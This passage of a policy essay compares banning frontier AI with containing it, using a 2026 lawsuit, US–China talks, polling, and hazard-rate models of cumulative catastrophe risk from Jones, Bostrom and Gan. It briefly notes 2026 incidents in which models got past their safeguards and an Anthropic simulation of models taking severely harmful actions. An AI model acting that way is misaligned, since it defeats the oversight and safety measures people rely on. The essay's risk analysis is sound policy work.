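The gain-of-function example is weaker now because the same kind of research is under a ban with no end date, which makes Barnett's concern more persuasive. Belrose also predicted that the end of a pause would become a political dispute with little connection to the state of safety research, and something similar happened in biology. Supporters of a ban can answer that an indefinite ban on superintelligence is better than one that ends too early.

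The opponents in 2023 were closer to the supporters than the titles of their essays suggest. In the comments under her essay, Belrose supported regulation based on tests for dangerous abilities and called a general slowdown more reasonable than a moratorium. Manheim compared safety reviews of AI to those in civil engineering, where lives also depend on the result. Both would have let developers continue under some kind of review, and they disagreed mainly about whether training should be legal before that review.

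### The lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit organisations asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing more advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. The plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. They also quote warnings from the companies' own executives. No court has ruled on the claims.

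The advocacy groups suing AI companies object that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products "as inevitable" (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Their argument is appealing but difficult to make under the law, because private plaintiffs normally have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, and most of the harm these groups fear is in the future. A victory would also bind only the companies they sued. Chinese developers could continue, so the result would be the kind of partial pause that both Belrose and Manheim warned against.

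### Congress and public opinion

Congress has not regulated frontier AI. Swenson reports that President Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves but is open to more guardrails, and that the Democrats who won control of Congress in November stress the need for regulation. Existing bills mostly propose containment. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them. Bills that the current Congress does not pass will lapse in January 2027.

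A president could act faster by executive order, but the next one could cancel it, as happened repeatedly with gain-of-function research. The 2023 essay *We're not ready* suggests that a ban on building larger models could help even if enforcement is weak at first, because it would show other countries how serious the danger is. An order that other countries expected the next president to revoke would send a much weaker signal.

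Some company leaders now want a slower pace too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes the risks worse but does not think the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed the slowdown. That is a good reason for someone else to set the limits, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

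Polls suggest that Americans would support strict rules. In a national survey that the Future of Life Institute released with its statement, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73 per cent wanted robust regulation. Only 5 per cent supported the current lack of regulation. The other 95 per cent include people who are undecided, so the survey does not support the conclusion of the institute's president, Max Tegmark, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The institute campaigns for a ban, and the survey predates the incidents of 2026.

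### The United States and China

A global ban would need both the United States and China, and the two governments have so far discussed only much smaller steps. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account referred to keeping AI under human control.

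The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Even if the agreement exists, it would restrict how armies use AI, not how companies train it. The incident channel is closer to MIRI's plan, which starts with transparency and building confidence before either side has to declare its chips.

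## Risk accumulated over decades under each strategy

A small yearly risk can become a large one over fifty years, so comparing containment with prohibition requires some idea of how the hazard rate changes over time under each. The hazard rate is the chance of a catastrophe in a given year if none has happened before. A catastrophe here means a disaster humanity could not recover from, such as extinction or permanent loss of control over AI. A simple model makes the comparison concrete, though its numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

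### Containment with a constant or falling hazard

If containment leaves a constant 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of a century without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. For two centuries it is 13 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero over longer periods.

Suppose instead that the hazard is 1 per cent a year in the first decade and halves every decade after that. The yearly hazards add up to 10 per cent in the first decade, 5 per cent in the second and 2.5 per cent in the third, and the total never passes 20 per cent. When small yearly hazards add up to *H*, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about e^(−*H*), so here it never falls below about 82 per cent, however long the period.

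If each halving takes thirty years instead of ten, the long-run chance of survival drops to 55 per cent. Even a hazard that falls towards zero can fall too slowly. If it is 1 per cent a year in the first decade, half of that in the second, a third in the third and so on, the total grows without limit and the chance of survival keeps falling towards zero. That chance is 75 per cent after a century and 47 per cent after ten thousand years.

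*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the general condition that long-run survival is possible only if the hazard, added up over all future time, is finite. Containment can therefore work as a long-run strategy only if safeguards improve fast enough to keep that total finite while the contained systems become more capable.

A constant hazard also makes a short delay less valuable. At 1 per cent a year, humanity would last about 100 years on average, and removing the hazard entirely for one year would add only about one year to that. *High risk, low reward* argues more generally that high existential risk reduces the value of lowering it. A pause is worth much more if the years after it are safe.

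### A ban that may break

Under prohibition, let *b* be the yearly chance that the ban breaks, because somebody cheats or governments repeal it. Let *c* be the chance that a catastrophe follows. The risk over *Y* years is then:

*c* × [1 − (1 − *b*)^*Y*]

If the annual chance that the ban breaks, *b*, is 2 per cent, the ban has a 64 per cent chance of breaking within fifty years. If the chance that a break leads to catastrophe, *c*, is 0.3, the risk of catastrophe over that period is about 19 per cent. Containment with a constant annual risk of 0.5 per cent gives about 22 per cent. Modest changes to the assumptions can widen or reverse this small gap.

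| Assumptions | Containment, 50 years | Prohibition, 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 22% | 19% |
| *c* is half as large | 22% | 10% |
| The containment hazard halves every decade | 9% | 19% |
| Both of these changes | 9% | 10% |
| Governments restore the ban after every harmless breach | 22% | 26% |

The last row differs because the formula assumes that a ban can break only once, and that the danger is over if no catastrophe follows. Under those assumptions, the risk can never exceed *c*. If governments restore the ban each time it breaks, it can break again, and the hazard is *b* × *c*, or 0.6 per cent a year. Over a century, the risk is 26 per cent under a ban that can break only once, 45 per cent under one that can break repeatedly, and 39 per cent under containment at a constant hazard.

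### What history suggests about each number

Biology gives only a rough idea of the hazard under containment. Estimates of the yearly chance that a pathogen escapes from a laboratory differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and most escapes do not start an outbreak. There is no comparable rate for AI. The incidents of 2026 show that models can get past their safeguards, but none came close to a catastrophe, and future models will be able to do more damage.

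Some evidence suggests that the hazard can fall. After the last smallpox death, governments cut the number of laboratories holding the virus. In Anthropic's simulation of its worst incident, newer models took a severely harmful action less than half as often as the model involved in the incident. But the hazard also depends on how many copies of the models are running and what they can do, and both are increasing. Anthropic also loosened its rules as its models approached the thresholds.

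The evidence on *b* is mixed. The Soviet Union violated the ban on biological weapons from the start, whereas the select agent law has lasted more than twenty years. None of the American executive policies on gain-of-function research lasted longer than about seven and a half years. If a ban on AI lasted that long on average, *b* would be about 13 per cent, and the ban would almost certainly break within fifty years. A treaty with inspectors might last much longer, but none of the biological bans covered anything as profitable as AI.

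The parameter *c* is the least understood. The Soviet biological weapons programme killed people at Sverdlovsk but did not start a pandemic, so a broken ban need not lead to a catastrophe. For AI, *c* would be higher if a secret project skipped safeguards or if developers suddenly used hardware accumulated over years. It would be lower if safety researchers had used the time under the ban well. It would probably also change during the ban, but the model treats *c* as constant.

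### The benefits a ban gives up

A ban that never breaks gets a perfect score in a model that counts only catastrophes, even if people would have been far better off with AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighs the risk of catastrophe against economic growth. In the simpler of two models, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and society chooses how long to run the AI.

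How long society should keep using the AI depends on the value of a year of life. Jones puts this at about $250,000 in the United States, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. The value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. Society should stop using the AI when the value of a year of life, as a multiple of yearly consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk, it should stop when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption.

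How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines as people get richer. Suppose that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 per cent, society should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, it should not start at all. Under a standard assumption in which the benefit declines faster, society should stop after four and a half years even at a yearly risk of 1 per cent, having accepted a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

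Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than wealth does. In Jones's other model, AI carries a one-time risk when people first use it. Under the same cautious assumption, 10 per cent growth justifies a risk of up to about 5 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29 per cent. Jones describes the yearly risks in the simpler model as "completely made up", and leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk is lower.

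In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing. On those numbers, launching it immediately gives them longer lives on average than never launching it, unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97 per cent. That limit is high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure, and would be 33 per cent if superintelligence added only 20 years.

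The best time to launch also depends on how fast safety improves. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the chance of a catastrophe if the launch happens today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Suppose *p* is 50 per cent. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth every year, the best delay is about nine years. If it cuts the risk by half every year, the best delay is four years. If it cuts the risk by only 1 per cent a year, under the formula it is best to launch immediately, because the deaths during a delay would outweigh the small gain in safety.

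In a more detailed version, safety improves fastest just after a capable system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. Bostrom therefore favours developing the system quickly and pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, which is nearly the opposite of a ban on development.

The calculation counts only people alive now. Bostrom acknowledges that anyone who also counts future generations could accept much longer delays. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds arguments for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic on the forum LessWrong expected people to quote *Optimal timing for superintelligence* in support of going faster, whatever its caveats. Bostrom replied that counting only existing people was one part of a more plausible view, not a position to endorse all things considered.

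The acceptable level of risk also depends on who decides. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. A company or government deciding alone may therefore end a pause earlier than humanity as a whole would want.

### Other dangers during a long ban

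A ban on AI would not remove the risks of nuclear war or engineered pandemics. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that a world that stops developing technology is stuck with its existing hazard, so a catastrophe is eventually certain. They imagine sending the world back to 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repetitions one would end in disaster.

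*Existential Risk and Growth* gives two reasons why faster progress is usually safer. It shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology, and it makes people richer, which makes them willing to give up more consumption for safety. The hazard may therefore rise and then fall as technology advances, a pattern the paper calls an "existential risk Kuznets curve". The revised 2025 version concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

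This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress but a weaker one against banning a single technology, because it assumes that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which accelerating only the dangerous ones reduces the chance of survival to zero. Under a ban on more capable AI, scientists could still improve vaccines and disease monitoring.

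The argument works best for state risk, the danger of remaining at a given level of technology. AI may also carry a large transition risk, the danger of moving to a new level. Moving faster does not necessarily reduce that risk, and never moving to the new level avoids it. The Kuznets curve also requires that people can still change course once they are rich enough to want to. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that the curve can fail to appear if AI systems' values become fixed early.

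AI could reduce or increase the other dangers. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that AI advances biology in general, including the knowledge needed to make an extinction-level pathogen, well before it can reliably prevent anyone from using one. Commenters reply that AI also speeds up defence, and that governments could steer it towards detecting outbreaks. As with open-weight models, the case for defence is stronger for software than for biology.

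If other dangers carry a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year, the fifty-year risk under the ban in the original example rises from 19 to 27 per cent. If contained AI removed those dangers completely, the risk under containment would stay at 22 per cent, and containment would be safer. If AI doubled them, the risk under containment would rise to 36 per cent.

### Power and permanence

Enforcing a ban could concentrate power. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explores this problem and compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

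The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, governments cannot reliably stop every small group from doing terrible things, countries cannot reliably solve their most serious common problems, and some people would destroy civilisation if they could. If nuclear bombs had needed only glass, metal and a battery, for example, a few such people could have ruined many cities.

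If the hypothesis is true, better safeguards at responsible companies would not reduce the risk enough, because one reckless developer could still cause the catastrophe. But Bostrom sees little promise in a general halt to invention, which would be almost impossible to enforce and harmful enough to count as an existential catastrophe itself. He prefers to slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them.

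General protection would need extremely effective policing and strong global governance. In one imagined system, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software monitors them for suspicious behaviour. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Bostrom recognises that such a system could protect a despot from rebellion, and that a captured world government might never let anyone try an alternative. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world as vulnerable as the hypothesis suggests, and warns against relying too much on governance.

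Inspecting large data centres would be far less intrusive than the tags, but a ban would need closer surveillance as training became possible on fewer chips. If enforcement carried even a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a permanent tyranny, the cumulative risk over fifty years would be about 5 per cent. Containment carries a similar risk if it leaves a few companies in control of extremely powerful systems, so only the difference between the two risks should count against a ban.

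A ban might also never end. Bostrom thinks this is especially likely under a tightly enforced global agreement, because development could not continue in any country. Each generation of leaders might be healthy enough to gain from waiting a few more decades, and so might extend the ban. Yet even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who want a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. The harm from a permanent ban would depend on how many of the hoped-for benefits of superintelligence people could get from weaker AI and ordinary science.

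### A halt followed by containment

One way to combine the strategies is to halt the work until safeguards exist and then allow it under containment, as the biologists did in 1974. Suppose a ban with the original *b* and *c* lasts ten years, followed by forty years of containment. If researchers cut the containment hazard from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent a year during the halt, the total risk over the fifty years is about 9 per cent. If they learn nothing and the hazard stays at 0.5 per cent, the total risk is 23 per cent, slightly worse than with containment from the beginning.

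The halt therefore reduces the risk only if researchers learn more during it than they would have learned by continuing. If the hazard would have halved every decade under containment anyway, the risk without a halt would also have been about 9 per cent. Supporters and opponents of a halt disagree about whether researchers would learn more by halting or by continuing.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models such a halt in detail for a single AI company. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms the best human experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of irreversible loss of control. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

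Gan asks whether a regulator could promise to keep the hazard below roughly 1 per cent a month and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival could not catch up. Without better safeguards, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times that limit, so safety research would have to halve it nearly six times. If the company used all its computing power for this research, each halving would take about three months, and the work would take at least 17 of the 30 months available.

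The company could keep both promises by doing only safety research at first and then carrying out the development it would have done at full speed. Computing power grows fourfold a year in this scenario, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power to match the original pace, instead of half, and can use much of the rest for safety. In one version of this policy, the risk falls to 8 per cent even at the lowest research productivity that lets the company keep both promises. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of the company's services over five years.

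The result depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. A limit of 1 per cent a month would be far too high for the long run, because a hazard that stayed at that level for ten years would produce a total risk of 70 per cent. Such a limit makes sense only for a short, dangerous period that ends with much better safeguards.

The timing of a halt also matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same 75 per cent starting risk and places three quarters of the total hazard in the last three months of full-speed development. A halt just before those months could still prevent most of the danger, if people recognised in time that they were approaching. Models already in use would still pose some danger, which would fall as researchers learned more.

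### A ban above a line

Governments could also ban the most dangerous work permanently and contain the rest. MIRI's draft agreement does this with limits on training, and the 2026 policy on gain-of-function research does it with definitions of harmful outcomes.

In the model, if permitted work below the line has a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year and the ban above it keeps the original *b* and *c*, the combined risk over fifty years is about 23 per cent, no better than containing everything. Drawing a line helps only if it makes the ban more durable or a breach less dangerous. It might make the ban more durable, because people who already benefit from permitted AI have less reason to cheat or to demand repeal. If that halved *b*, the combined risk would fall to about 16 per cent. Researchers could also lower *c* by learning from permitted work how to control stronger systems.

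But permitted work can also make the ban easier to break. Engineers who are allowed to improve models below the limit will find better algorithms and train more people to use them, and both would help anyone who wanted to exceed it. A low limit reduces this problem but gives up more of the benefits. Each time governments lowered a limit based on computing power, companies and rival countries would have another chance to argue for a higher one.
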